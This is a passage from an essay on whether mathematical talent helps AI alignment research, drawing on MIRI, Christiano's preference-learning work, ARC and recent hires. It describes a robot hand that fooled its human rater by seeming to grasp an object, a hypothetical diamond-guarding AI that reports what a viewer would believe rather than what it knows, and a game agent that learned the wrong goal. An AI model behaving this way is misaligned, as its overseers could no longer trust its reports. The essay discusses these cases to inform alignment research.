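Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, found MIRI's research hard to assess. In 2016 it arranged reviews of five of MIRI's best recent results. MIRI (2016) reported that the outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, were generally negative. They thought two of the papers, both on problems closely related to logical induction, were unimportant and that these lines of research were unlikely to be productive. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations".

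*Logical Induction* came out that same month. The next year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. A major reason was a very positive review of *Logical Induction* by a leading machine learning researcher. This reviewer had read a different paper from the first reviewers, so the reviews don't directly contradict each other. But either the first reviewers had underestimated a line of research that was about to succeed, or the later reviewer was too generous.

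MIRI turned to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. In 2020 Soares wrote that this work had "largely failed", referring to the newer research and not to MIRI's earlier mathematics. In a 2024 strategy update, however, MIRI looked back over all its research and said that not much progress had been made relative to what was needed. By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) considered alignment research "far too slow" to prevent disaster and was putting most of its effort into informing policymakers and the public.

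MIRI set a very demanding standard. It wanted to solve alignment for smarter-than-human AI before anyone built such a system, and it thought the rest of the field was failing too. Mathematicians could have done excellent work and still not have met that standard.

In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee called the team working on the theory of agents "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee was addressing possible donors, so this is not a neutral assessment. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update defended this kind of research on different grounds, arguing that only about 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Shared assumptions can mislead a field, as when physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light,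 because they had the same mistaken idea of space and time.

If the commenter is right, an employer should look for people with varied assumptions, and another ten mathematicians with the same training might add little. Soares and Yudkowsky are gloomier, and think people should find ways to raise their own intelligence before trying to solve alignment. Neither view is based on a comparison of mathematicians with philosophers or engineers who had the same money and time.

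### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2008 and studied mathematics at MIT. At MIRI's early workshops, he worked on how a formal system could assign probabilities to statements about its own truth, but his best-known work is an experiment.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily describe in a formula. One example was a backflip by a simulated robot. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one each time. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

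*e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

so a clip that is one point ahead has about a 73 percent chance of being chosen. The robot then practised whatever earned high scores. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

AI companies later used this approach to turn language models into helpful chatbots. The formula was decades old, and none of this required olympiad mathematics. Christiano's mathematical talent may have reflected abilities that also made him good at other research, which would be selection rather than transfer. But the paper had six authors, and one career isn't enough evidence to tell selection from transfer. Researchers disagree about how much the method helped alignment. It made models better at doing what people want, but it also made them more useful, which may have sped up the development of dangerous ones.

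The method can reward behavior that only looks right to the person judging it. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the person watching rewarded it. This weakness led back to theoretical work. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, and its first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, addresses the general form of this problem, which the imaginary Alice in Wentworth's essay gave up on.

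Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and answers questions about whether it is still there. Training might teach the system to report what it knows, or to predict what a person watching the camera feed would believe. The two behaviors give the same answers whenever the person is right, so ordinary training examples can't distinguish between them. They differ if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

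At ARC, one researcher would propose a training method for the system, and another would try to describe a situation where the method would fail. Mathematicians use counterexamples similarly. This is one of the clearer cases of a mathematical habit helping with a conceptual problem, though philosophers use counterexamples too. The report found many flaws in the proposals but no complete solution.

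### Contributors from other backgrounds

Important contributors have come from outside mathematics. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, has led work on the character and values of Anthropic's Claude models. Chris Olah, who has no university degree, helped found the study of what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky didn't attend high school or college.

Soares was a programmer. MIRI says he quickly improved his mathematics with textbooks from its list of recommended courses, which allowed him to attend a workshop in 2013. He became MIRI's executive director in 2015 and co-wrote *Logical Induction* the following year. People can therefore learn some of the necessary mathematics after deciding to work on alignment.

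Top mathematicians are too rare to supply most of the field's good researchers, so these examples don't show that mathematical talent is unimportant. Estimating a mathematician's chance of success would require counting the mathematicians, philosophers and programmers who tried and failed, and they are much less famous than those who succeeded.

### Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI

Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. He considers safety the most important question of our time and thinks an AI laboratory is the best place for him to work on it, according to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Rieger, 2026). A machine learning professor compared the move to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager".

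Cohen (2026) reports in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* profile, that Tsimerman wants to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to AI, whereas the joke assumes he will have little use for mathematics. Tsimerman is on leave from the University of Toronto and had already stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI.

Before the move, Tsimerman had written about the danger with Critch, a friend from mathematics camp. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans into five categories, according to who intended the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, an AI system or nobody. A scenario that fits several categories goes into whichever comes first in that list.

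In their example where no one intends to kill, robots come to dominate the economy, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People lose their political power and most starve. In another example, countries program drones to respond automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and each response triggers a larger one.

The classification is tidy, but it is easy to cover every case when the first division is a yes-or-no question. The paper doesn't estimate how likely each kind of disaster is, and Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out solutions. They wanted to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and the stories provide an answer. The paper is weak evidence about how good Tsimerman will be at solving alignment problems, and he hasn't been at OpenAI long enough for anyone to judge his work there. Fields medallists who change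 subject, even within mathematics, often take longer to produce papers.

### Levine's open problems

Levine's 2026 collection of problems for mathematicians repeats part of MIRI's experiment. It describes eight problems, arranged by field so that mathematicians can find the problems in their own. This arrangement suits AI safety, which alkjash describes in *AI safety for mathematicians* as a network of connected problems rather than a single problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

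One problem comes from a video game in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still went right. Levine reduces the game to a single line and trains a small neural network to imitate perfect play. In a fraction *ε* of the training games, the coin is in a random place. The problem is to calculate the probability that the trained network goes right when the coin is to its left. Nobody has solved it, even for a network with two neurons in its middle layer and *ε* equal to zero.

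A solution would be a small part of a theory of when training gives a model the wrong goal. A mathematician could find it without knowing anything about alignment, but someone would still have to judge whether a similar result holds for models with billions of parameters.

In one night in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 produced about 200 pages of possible problems. Levine then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether each was unsolved, clearly stated and plausibly relevant to safety. While checking one problem, the model found a gap in Critch's published proof of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch corrected the theorem, and a version of it now has a computer-checked proof.

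AI models can find mistakes in an expert's proofs, and a computer can check mathematicians' solutions. It is harder to check whether the work is relevant to alignment, which is also what MIRI thought outsiders had gotten wrong in 2013.

### Entry tests and later research

Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors for a first research project, could help measure how well mathematical talent predicts the quality of someone's alignment research. They could give applicants a mathematics test and, several years later, ask independent judges to grade their research.

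MIRI's figures for 2013 give an idea of how selective the process can be. It received 227 serious applications to its workshops in about half a year. By the end of the year, it considered 60 of the applicants promising and still had 47 applications to process. Of the 60, 23 had attended a workshop. MIRI expected to hire two of the year's workshop participants. The figures don't compare people's mathematical records with the quality of their later work.

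Even with the right data, a real relationship would be hard to detect. If skill in mathematics and skill in alignment research have a correlation of 0.5 in the general population, the correlation falls to about 0.18 among the top 1 percent in mathematics. A study would need about 240 such people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If luck and the judges' tastes account for half of the variation in research grades, the study would need about 480. With 35 people, as in MIRI's workshops, it could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.46.

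### Paid trials

Employers also want qualities that a mathematics test may miss. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations* lists "excellent judgment" and "comfort with ambiguity" but not earlier experience in alignment. A paid trial project can test these qualities directly, since the employer sees how someone handles the actual work.

MIRI's workshops served partly as trials for potential hires. MIRI expected most workshops to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000, or roughly $600 to $1,250 a person, much less than a year's salary. MIRI wrote in its research guide that perhaps the shortest path to a job there was to study the listed material, attend workshops and show an ability to contribute. In 2014 it hired Soares, who did not have a doctorate in mathematics.

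A contest can test far more people. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for ideas on how to get AI systems to report what they know. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A judge could reject a proposal by describing a situation in which it would fail, and the entrant could check whether the objection was right.

Much conceptual work has no such test, so a trial would depend on judges' opinions. The mixed reviews of MIRI's research show how uncertain those opinions can be. More judges would help if the differences between them were mostly random. For example, if any two judges' grades correlate at 0.3, the average grade from eight judges would correlate at 0.77 with the average from another eight. But eight experts' time is expensive, and averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share. Judges from MIRI might favour newcomers who think like MIRI, and computer science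 professors might favour work that resembles their own.

An employer could instead choose judges who disagree about alignment, then support anyone whom at least one judge rates very highly. More poor work would get through, but good but unusual work would have a better chance. Open Philanthropy did something similar in 2017, when it gave a lot of weight to one enthusiastic review.
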